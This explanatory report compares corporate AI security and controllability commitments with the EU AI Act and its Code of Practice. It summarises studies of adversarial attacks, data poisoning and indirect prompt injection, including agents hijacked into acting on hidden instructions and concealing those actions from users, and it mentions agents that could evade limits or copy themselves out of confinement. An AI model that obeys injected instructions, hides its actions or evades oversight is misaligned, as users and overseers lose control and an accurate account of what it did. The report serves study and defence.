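# Security, controllability and deployment assurance in corporate AI governance: company frameworks and binding regulation compared

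## The principles and the documents that contain them

Corporate AI governance is the set of rules and procedures by which a company decides how it builds, sells and uses artificial intelligence. Much of it is voluntary. Large technology firms publish statements of what they want their AI systems to be, and three aims recur. Security means that a system keeps working under errors and attack, and that outsiders cannot steal it or tamper with it. Controllability means that the people responsible for a system can direct, correct and stop it. Deployment assurance means grounds for confidence that whoever uses the system does so lawfully, safely and for its stated purpose. Governments in the European Union, China and the United States have since made laws on some of the same matters, so a word like "security" can now appear both in a company's marketing and in a law enforced by fines. How much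 a firm has promised depends on how it defines the word and on the kind of document that contains the definition.

Responsibility also depends on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a hospital buys a tool that reads medical scans, the hospital is the deployer and the firm that built and sold the tool is the provider. A company that uses its own model in its own business is both.

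### Huawei's seven objectives

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and AI chips, published the white paper *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection* in September 2019 and presented it at its annual conference in Shanghai. The paper is about thirty pages long and lists seven "governance objectives" that cover all three aims.

Under its "system security and controllability" objective, Huawei asks for systems that are robust, stable and adaptable enough to be secure, and that can supply "security attestation". Robustness is how well a system keeps working under errors, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attack. Attestation, in ordinary technical use, is evidence that a system is in the state its maker describes. The objective does not specify how robust a system must be or who should receive the evidence.

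Although "controllability" is in the objective's name, the definition does not cover a person's ability to direct the system or switch it off. Elsewhere in the paper, Huawei recommends some measures of that sort, such as falling back to fixed rules when a model is unsure, but they are not part of the objective. A system could therefore meet the definition in full and still be hard for its operators to stop.

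"Deployment objective assurance" requires the deployment and use of AI to satisfy "lawfulness, fairness, security, privacy protection, and no misuse, as well as deployment purposes". Fairness, security and privacy protection repeat other objectives on the list, so the definition adds lawfulness, the exclusion of misuse, and fit with the purpose of the deployment. "Deployment purposes" is ambiguous, because it could cover delivering the result a customer paid for, keeping a system within the limits of its approved use, or both. The diagram that assigns responsibilities lists the deployer's task as "commercial objective assurance", which suggests that the purpose is at least partly the customer's business goal.

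The remaining five objectives are transparency and traceability, privacy protection, fairness, data management, and competence (the knowledge and skills needed to run AI securely). Only the definition of privacy protection names a statute, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In 2019 there was little law to cite for most of the others, and Huawei listed the absence of rules on algorithm accountability among the industry's challenges.

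Three months earlier, China's National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence had used similar vocabulary in its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of eight national principles that includes "Safety and Controllability" and "Shared Responsibility". The document called for systems that are more traceable and "easier to audit and monitor", for better robustness, and for a strict ban on using AI for illegal activities. Despite the resemblance, Huawei's own account relates its objectives to other frameworks. A slide in Alan Tang's talk *AI Security and Privacy Governance* (2019) sets the seven objectives beside frameworks such as the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, the OECD's principles and Singapore's model framework. The Chinese principles are not among those named, though the slide's list is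 open-ended. Tang said Huawei had reviewed around 200 regulations, standards and studies.

### Who answers for which objective

Huawei attached a "shared responsibility model" to the list. It divides the work among five roles in the industry and makes lawmakers responsible for writing the laws that define each party's duties.

Full-stack solution providers, who supply the chips, the software framework and ready-made models, are responsible for security and controllability, and must make those models explainable and traceable. Application developers choose models, adapt them to a task and help the deployer reach its objectives. The deployer is responsible for deployment objectives and for security and privacy risks while the system is running. Data collectors are responsible for lawful collection, including consent, and for the quality and security of the data. Customers must follow the product's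 instructions. Every role is responsible for privacy protection, data management and competence. No role is assigned fairness separately, and the deployer is responsible for it only because the definition of deployment objective assurance includes it.

Huawei puts its own AI products in the full-stack role, so it takes on system security and controllability itself and leaves deployment objective assurance largely to its customers. There is a reasonable case for this, since a chip supplier cannot see what a hospital does with a diagnostic tool. But it means that, for most of Huawei's sales, deployment objective assurance describes what other companies should do. The exceptions are Huawei's internal uses of AI, such as recruitment and contract review, and the services it runs for phone owners. Huawei describes a concrete procedure for high-risk business of this kind. HiAI, its AI platform for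 phones, needs approval from both the global security and privacy officer and the chief legal officer before deployment. An auditor with access to the files could check for both approvals.

The division works less well when more than one role could be responsible for a failure. The white paper's examples of harm include facial recognition software that matched photographs of government officials with criminals' mug shots because somebody had set its parameters badly. The deployer is at fault if it chose the setting, but if the provider shipped it as the default, or never explained what it did, the provider has failed on competence, which requires it to specify what users need to know. The model has no rule for deciding between them. Huawei concedes that AI products depend heavily on third-party technology and that consumers struggle to trace a problem to its cause. It offers the allocation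 as a recommendation, "for reference purposes".

The paper's legal status is weaker still. Huawei says in the main text that it would rather close the business than accept a request to use its products for malicious purposes. But on the last page it provides the document "as-is", disclaims all warranties, takes no responsibility for the document's accuracy and reserves the right to change the contents without notice.

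### What Huawei's later documents keep

Huawei's more recent documents use other lists. In April 2025 Ambrose Tang (2025), one of its security and privacy officers, presented seven different principles of AI security governance in *網絡安全趨勢與AI輔助業務變革機遇* ("Cyber security trends and opportunities for AI-assisted business change"): security as the foundation, compliance with the law, accountable managers, participation by all staff, independent verification, continual improvement, and integration into the business. These mostly describe how a company should organise itself, whereas the 2019 objectives mostly describe properties a system should have. Security and lawfulness appear in both lists, but the newer one has no counterpart to controllability, misuse or fit with purpose. Tang's slide assigns independent verification to ICSL, a laboratory inside Huawei, so the company would be checking itself.

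Huawei (2025), a September 2025 paper on data security, still uses the phrase "security and controllability", but to mean secure handling of data, not human command of an AI system. It says that realising the value of data must rest on "security and controllability" in this sense. The *Annual Report 2024* puts security above all commercial interests, and *Cyber Security and Privacy Protection*, a general policy page that was online in January 2026, repeats the guarantee without mentioning AI. As of April 2026, Huawei's list of security white papers included a 2018 paper on AI security and a 2024 one called "Security for AI Systems", but not the 2019 paper. The seven objectives seem to have dropped out of use, and a customer who wanted to hold Huawei to them would have trouble showing that they are still its policy.

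### How other firms word the same aims

Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and ZTE, a Chinese network equipment maker, both publish short pages of AI principles. Tencent lists five principles, while ZTE's *AI for All Safely, Securely and Trustworthy* is a set of headings with a few bullet points under each. Google Cloud's *Use AI securely and responsibly* covers the same subjects, but it is engineering guidance for customers who build AI systems on Google's servers, so its wording binds Google less than a statement of company principles would.

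| Firm | Security | Controllability | Deployment assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2019 | Yes: robustness, stability, adaptability, attestation | In the name of the objective, not in its definition | Yes: lawfulness, no misuse, fit with purpose |
| Tencent | Yes: data security, "safety red lines" | No; the nearest item is rapid handling of emergencies | In part: prevention of misuse, but no mention of lawfulness |
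| ZTE | Yes: "Security Assurance" across the product's life | "Controllable Risks", which concerns risks and not systems | In part: regulatory compliance, but no mention of misuse or purpose |
| Google Cloud | Yes: general and AI-specific security controls | People take part in key decisions when Google uses AI for its own security | In part: compliance requirements |

Every firm in the table names security, but their commitments on controllability are weaker. Neither Tencent nor ZTE promises that a person will be able to stop a system, and ZTE's "Controllable Risks" refers to the management process around the system rather than the system itself. Google Cloud's wording comes closest to human oversight, in which a person watches a system and can intervene, but it describes Google's own practice in one field and gives customers no assurance about the products they buy. On deployment, each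 firm covers only part of the subject. Tencent focuses on misuse and ZTE on compliance, which are different concerns because many harmful uses are legal.

Unlike Huawei's 2019 objectives, ZTE's page mentions third-party certification. This implies some outside review, but the page does not specify which products the certification covers or which standard applies.

### Six kinds of document

All the texts in the table are principles or guidance, the least demanding forms a promise can take. A principle states a general aim but gives no test of whether the company has met it. Huawei, for example, guarantees that commercial interests will never outweigh security, but no observable event would prove this false, since the company can describe any decision as consistent with it.

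In December 2024, Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were among the firms that signed joint safety commitments drawn up through the China AI Industry Alliance. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the signatories undertake to set up risk management teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. It is possible to check whether a company has set up a team, but not whether its testing was rigorous until someone defines "rigorous".

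Companies set out specific requirements in their internal standards. Huawei's data security framework, published in 2025, has 84 control measures grouped under 30 items and 11 domains. The head of each business unit is the primary owner of its data security. The three levels of checking are self-checks by the unit, inspections by data security teams, and audits. Only data that meets the company's standards may be used to train models. The limitation is that the company writes and applies the rules itself and can change them. Huawei notes that the number of measures may change.

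Developers of the most capable general-purpose models use a newer form, the frontier safety framework, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A technical standard comes from a standards body and applies to any firm that adopts it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. BriefGlance's *Huawei Thailand Cybersecurity Chief Warns AI Exposes Governance Gaps* (2026), a brief event summary, reports that a Huawei officer in Thailand cited it as a standard the company follows. Certification to this kind of standard attests to a company's management procedures but does not show that a particular model withstands a particular attack. A statute applies whether or not the company agrees, and gives a public authority or a court the power to act on a breach.

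The difference is easiest to see in a single promise. The example sentences below are invented and concern the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

| Kind of document | The promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "We keep our models secure." | Nothing definite |
| Joint pledge | "Each signatory will appoint a team to protect its models and publish a yearly account of that team's work." | Whether the team and the account exist |
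| Internal standard | "Only listed engineers may open the weights, and the security team reviews the access log every month." | The log, if the company opens its files |
| Frontier safety framework | "If tests show that a model gives serious help with cyberattacks, we will not release it until two people must approve every access to its weights." | The test result, the release date and the approval rule, if the company discloses them |
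| Technical standard | "The system passes if an assessor who tries every listed method for ten days obtains no part of the weights." | Pass or fail |
| Statute | "A developer above the size threshold must pass that test every year or pay a fine." | Pass or fail, and whether the regulator acted |

The order is not strict, because testability and legal force are separate properties. A precise internal standard can be far easier to test than a law that requires only "appropriate" security, and a technical standard with an exact pass mark does not bind a firm that ignores it. An outsider can make a company keep a promise only if the promise is both testable and legally binding.

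Some documents also fall between the categories. In May 2026 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued guidelines on ethics and safety in AI applications. Although they come from a standards body, China Daily (2026) reports that they are officially described as a "principle-based and reference technical document", which in practice makes them closer to a principle than to a test. Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft them. Huawei and Alibaba are also acknowledged in the same committee's AI safety governance framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks this framework may become a basis for later policy.

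Laws also shape company frameworks. Huawei built its 84 measures from the laws and standards of several jurisdictions, including the EU's AI Act. It split them into single clauses, grouped the clauses that apply to the same situation, and condensed each group into an instruction for its business units. Some of what looks like voluntary company policy therefore restates legal requirements, and the company has less freedom to change those rules than it appears to have.

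## System security: withstanding errors, attacks and theft

Every firm compared so far promises security, but the word covers three properties that need different tests. A system is reliable if it keeps working when a server times out or a user words a request oddly. It resists attack if it keeps working while somebody tries to make it fail. Its weights are secure if nobody can copy them without permission. A company can achieve one of these without the others. A chatbot whose weights are kept in a guarded data centre may still follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email, and a reliable medical classifier may give wrong answers if somebody alters a scan too slightly for a doctor to notice. Huawei's 2019 security objective does not separate reliability from resistance to attack, and the paper covers theft only in its technical chapters.

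### Ordinary errors

Reliability is the easiest of these to test because the tester does not have to imitate an attacker. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as databases and web services. They ran the tasks under normal conditions, then again with failing tools, with reordered data fields or a new date format, or with reworded instructions. The robustness score is the accuracy under the change divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks normally and 60 when its tools fail scores 0.75.

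They also repeated tasks under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases while accuracy rose, and that the major developers' models scored similarly. They identify consistency and the ability to recognise when a failure is likely as the areas that most need work. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a system will behave consistently. The robustness score should also be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that solves 20 out of 100 tasks whether or not faults occur gets a perfect score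 of 1.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker searches for the inputs on which a system fails, so average performance is a poor guide to performance under attack. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC define the main methods of attack in a draft standard on AI cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence* (2026, prEN 18282). An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the system behave very differently. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Huawei mentions a case in which a small amount of malicious data could cause significant errors in the drug doses recommended for nearly half of patients. In indirect prompt injection, which mainly affects language models, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text.

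Adversarial examples have an exact measure, the adversarial error. It is the expected share of inputs for which at least one permitted small change makes the model wrong:

adversarial error = E [ max over δ in Δ of 1( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ]

x is an input, y is its correct answer and f is the model. The change δ comes from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes that alter each pixel by at most 2%. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Taking the maximum means that an input counts as an error if any permitted change makes the model's answer wrong, and E averages over the inputs the system will receive. Making no change is always permitted, so adversarial error is never lower than ordinary error.

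Suppose a classifier is right on 95 of 100 unaltered images, but on only 40 after an attacker makes small changes to them within a set limit. Its ordinary error is 5% and its adversarial error is 60%, which counts the 5 images it already got wrong and 55 it gets wrong only after the attack. The firm can truthfully report 95% accuracy in a brochure that also calls the classifier "robust", and a customer reading it would have no way to tell that the adversarial error had been measured.

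The 60% attack success rate is a lower bound, because no real test tries every permitted change. A more skilful attacker might succeed on some of the 40 images that survived. The rate falls if the attacker can make only smaller changes or knows less about the model. A firm's claim that its system resists attack therefore means little unless the firm states how the test was run, what changes were permitted and what the attacker knew.

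The formula also covers only altered inputs, so it leaves out poisoning, which changes f itself. With hidden instructions, Δ is no longer a set of small changes, because an attacker who controls an email can write anything in it. Researchers cannot list every possible text, so they measure how often the attacks they have tried succeed.

### Defences in Huawei's paper

Huawei recommends four defences that are still in general use, with a line or two on each and no account of their limits.

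In adversarial training, the developer generates altered inputs that fool the model, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. This lowers the adversarial error for the kinds of change the developer chose, but it does much less against other kinds and often makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, so that disagreement among them serves as a warning. Ensembles help when the models fail on different inputs. However, models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, and an attack built against one often works on the rest.

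A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. In its *Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper*, Huawei (2025) describes such an area in its Ascend AI chips, where weights, user data and intermediate results stay during training and use. The paper also makes the "security attestation" of 2019 more specific by describing remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded and the customer compares it with the expected record before handing over data or keys. The sealed area protects against theft and tampering, but it does not stop the model inside from giving wrong answers to adversarial examples. Researchers have also extracted secrets from other makers' sealed areas by observing side effects such as timing. Huawei again supplies the document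 "AS IS", this time with an exception for anything the contract specifies, so a customer who wants to rely on these protections should get them written into the contract.

A model signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a recipient confirm who issued a model file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. A model that was poisoned before the developer signed it still passes this check. Signatures also don't protect against theft, because a thief can run the copied weights without checking the signature.

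### Defences for language models and agents

The 2019 paper predates today's language models, and prompt injection has since become one of the main security problems for agents. Developers defend against it by training models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting what an agent may do, so that an attacker who takes control of the agent gains little.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, an assistant checks a user's mail for urgent messages, and the attacker's text is meant to make it mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded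 only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this in its reply. This is a sensible test because users usually see only the reply.

Of 271,588 attack attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate leaves a substantial risk because attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% chance per attempt would give a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants had not begun to run out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, which suggests that an ensemble of language models would provide less protection than one would expect from the number of models.

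The competition was harder on the models than ordinary use would be. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. Several of the developers whose models took part have staff among the co-authors and have since released newer models, so the ranking matters less now than the finding that no model was immune.

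*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. The attacker was a language model that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds based on the defender's responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, revealed every secret the testers had planted, though Claude took longer. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

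If those attacks had been independent, zero failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.02%. They were not independent, and the filtering was probably easier than in most cases because the testers knew which secrets the filter had to look for. No such filter would catch the mail assistant in the competition, since marking a message as read is a normal part of its work. The result is still useful to anyone drafting a promise, because a customer can check that a filter runs on every reply, whereas a claim that a model resists manipulation depends on how long the attacker keeps trying.

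### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act is the legal duty closest to these promises, and it will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. It covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in a listed sensitive use such as hiring or medical devices. The table is based on the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

| Paragraph | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
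| 1 | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life | The level |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement | Which methods, and by when |
| 3 | The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them | Whether accuracy under attack counts |
| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies; in systems that keep learning, developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs | How much effort "possible" demands |
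| 5 | The system must be resilient to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance; "where appropriate", measures must address poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws | How strong an attacker, and how often an attack may succeed |

Companies and the Act use "robustness" differently. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article as using "robustness" for unintended causes of failure and "cybersecurity" for deliberate ones. On this reading, a company's claim that its product is robust against attack would fall under cybersecurity in the Act.

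Paragraph 3 leaves much to the provider. The maker of the invented classifier could satisfy it by declaring 95% accuracy. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not prescribe a measure such as adversarial error, so the provider could write a sentence about "tested resilience" instead of reporting the 60% figure.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that in paragraph 4 the Act treats robustness too narrowly, mainly as resilience to technical faults, with redundancy and fail-safe mechanisms as the principal remedies. The reliability results fit this criticism. A second server helps if the first one crashes, but if a model misunderstands a reworded request, an identical copy will tend to misunderstand it too. However, paragraph 4 also mentions errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, so a regulator could read it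 more broadly.

Paragraph 5 names the classic attacks but not prompt injection, which would have to count as an attack on the model's inputs or as a model flaw. The draft standard fills this gap by defining both direct and indirect prompt injection. Theft fits the paragraph less well because copying the weights does not alter the original system's use, outputs or performance, so only the term "confidentiality attacks" covers it. The draft standard's definition of these attacks includes extracting a model's parameters, but the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so copying the weights file with a stolen password is mostly a matter for those standards.

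### The Code of Practice and the theft of weights

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the EU's detailed text on stolen weights. It is part of a code of practice for general-purpose models, and companies may sign the code as a way of complying with the Act. The chapter covers only the most capable models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

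Each signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. State intelligence services belong only to the last group, so a company that does not expect them can leave them out. As an example of relevant guidance, the Code cites *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND that defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The Code does not require any particular level. Signatories must only tell the EU's AI Office how closely their measures match such guidance.

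Below the goal, the Code becomes much more concrete:

- **Storage.** The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
- **Access.** It authorises each person and program individually, reviews the authorisations at least every six months, and limits how much output the interfaces to the weights can release.
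- **Insiders.** It runs background checks on staff who could reach the weights. It also confines models in isolated environments so that a model cannot copy itself out.
- **Assurance.** It pays outsiders who find flaws, stages mock attacks, tests the integrity of its own staff, and keeps a team that responds to alarms.

An inspector could check most of the Code's requirements here, such as whether the register lists every copy and whether reviews are on time (one from eight months ago would be late). These requirements are far more definite than anything in the company principles, including Huawei's, although the Code and Huawei's paper both mention trusted execution environments.

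Some of the wording is weaker. Signatories must use trusted execution environments "as appropriate". They need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, which they initially judge for themselves. They may replace any listed measure with another that meets the same objective if they justify the change to the AI Office, and they may phase measures in as their models become more capable. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

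The Code also requires a signatory's safety measures, such as filters or training a model to refuse dangerous requests, to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past the refusals. The Code gives no figure for "sufficiently". Reliability gets even less attention. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act imposes no robustness duty on general-purpose models, and the Code lists poor reliability only as a possible source of large-scale risk. A general-purpose model that answers the same question differently each day therefore breaches no specific duty of robustness. If another firm builds it into a hiring tool, that firm must meet Article 15 for the finished system.

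### What "appropriate" means without finished standards

Until there is a standard, the provider has to decide what level is appropriate, and a regulator who disagrees has to argue the individual case. The appropriate level depends on how the system is used. If the invented classifier reads scans that come straight from a hospital's own machines, an attacker would have to break into the hospital first, and 40% accuracy under attack might be tolerable with good network security. If the same classifier checks identity photographs that strangers upload, every user is a possible attacker and 40% is plainly too low. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for either case. It is also unclear how its paragraphs fit together, since "appropriate" in paragraph 1 allows for cost and circumstance, while "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 seems to require maximum effort. The Code is a little clearer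 for general-purpose models, since its signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art.

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle such questions. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other areas. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat its system as compliant with the matching requirement unless there is evidence otherwise.

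The draft cybersecurity standard is the further advanced of the two. CEN and CENELEC took public comments on it from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and a catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The draft follows paragraph 5 closely, setting out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each listed attack. It also covers adversarial testing, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and criteria for accepting the result, none of which a claim of 95% accuracy specifies on its own.

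The draft will still leave providers some discretion. CEN and CENELEC state that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and they let a provider use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The first edition may also contain known faults. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well, and that the comments will wait for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, its first edition will still contain the problems that experts raised in the summer of 2026.

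Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July status sheet from Luxembourg, lists no European standard devoted to robustness among the major ones, though it includes the cybersecurity draft and a finished standard on quality management. It does list ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A provider can cite that series as evidence of good practice, but following it does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard would.

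## Controllability: directing, correcting and stopping a system

Huawei's definition of "system security and controllability" does not include a person who can intervene, and the technical recommendations later in the same white paper give nobody the job of stopping a system while it runs. The white paper sorts AI applications into five levels of increasing risk, from data analysis to automated decisions and actions. A system that makes decisions with human help must carry a recorder that stores its inputs, status and outputs, so that people can work out afterwards what went wrong. For fully automated systems, the goal is "continuous self-adaption in dynamic environments", which Huawei would pursue through safer training, groups of models that check one another, and a fallback to fixed rules.

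### Four meanings of "controllable"

Engineers often use "controllability" to mean predictable behaviour. An automatic brake that always engages at the same distance is controllable in this sense, even if the driver has no switch for it. Huawei's definition makes some sense if read this way, since a robust and stable system mostly does what its designers expect.

Controllability can also mean a person's power to intervene, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The paper also gives two conditions for real control. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and "tracing" means that the behaviour leads back to a person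 who understood it and could influence it. A bank's lending system might satisfy tracking by following every change in the bank's policy, but fail on tracing because nobody at the bank understands why it turns down certain customers.

Control has come to demand more of developers of capable agents, because an agent may find ways around its limits. The developer has to be able to direct and stop the agent even when it is, in effect, working against those limits. A stop button is little use if the agent does the damage before anyone checks what it is doing.

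*Anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", is the name of the fifth of China's 2019 AI governance principles. In it, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence calls for better "safety assessment and control capacities" without specifying who should exercise them. In technology procurement, the phrase can also refer to control over the supply chain, a meaning that English readers can easily miss. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to use far more "secure and controllable" technology, which foreign suppliers took as an instruction to buy Chinese. The regulator suspended the rule the following year. In the supply-chain sense, a chip could qualify because no foreign government can cut off its supply, regardless of what its operator can do with the software. Huawei had an obvious interest in supply-chain control in 2019, because the United States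 had restricted American firms from supplying it four months before the white paper came out. But Huawei's definition of the objective does not mention suppliers either.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

When a system goes wrong, a customer has somebody to call only if someone has the power to intervene. That power requires a person who has been given the job, understands the system well enough to notice trouble, has time to look, and has the authority and means to act. The system must also respond to the intervention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly ties error detection to whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work.

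The person using a system is often not the person overseeing it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient talking to a mental health chatbot while separate staff watch for danger, such as talk of suicide. If the company has no such staff, the patient is the only human in the loop. The paper also warns that poor working conditions can wear down overseers' attention, so appointing overseers is not enough.

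### Whether overseers notice errors

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence here, because researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

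Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so the loss among physicians who read a wrong one was probably larger than the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians would do better on their own. The results suggest that 20 hours of training is not enough protection against flawed recommendations.

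Experience makes people less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but even experts are often misled. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These are not estimates of clinical error, because a hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30% of scans, but they do show that a wrong suggestion can lead experts to misread scans they would usually read correctly.

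Better design can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. The half who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Part of the overseer's job had therefore passed to other models, and if those models share a mistake, the rating will show green for a wrong recommendation.

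Agents are harder to oversee than diagnostic tools because one task may involve dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants had to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. One participant, ordering a pizza with extras, believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in the cart, although the cart held two.

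The researchers then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old display. The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. Still, a company that advertises a clearer dashboard as better oversight should have to show that its users catch more errors.

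Some errors are visible only when many decisions are compared. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five job applicants, four of them equally qualified, with AI suggestions that ranged from neutral to severely biased. Any choice among equally qualified applicants is defensible on its own, so a manager who approves applicants one at a time could follow the job description exactly and never see the bias.

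The experiments mostly use artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for this and notes that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning. The experiments are good evidence that oversight can fail among trained and motivated people, but weak evidence of how often it fails in a given workplace.

### Time, authority and means

User complaints are one of the few sources of evidence from real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"), to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. A request to run a short installation script looks routine, for example,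 but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because people file reports when something goes wrong, the figures cannot show how common the problem is among all users. They do show that asking permission for every action can lead users to stop reviewing the requests.

Approving each step also has a weakness that more time would not fix. As the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests, a series of allowed actions can add up to something forbidden. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer files and to send email, but doing both can leak customer data.

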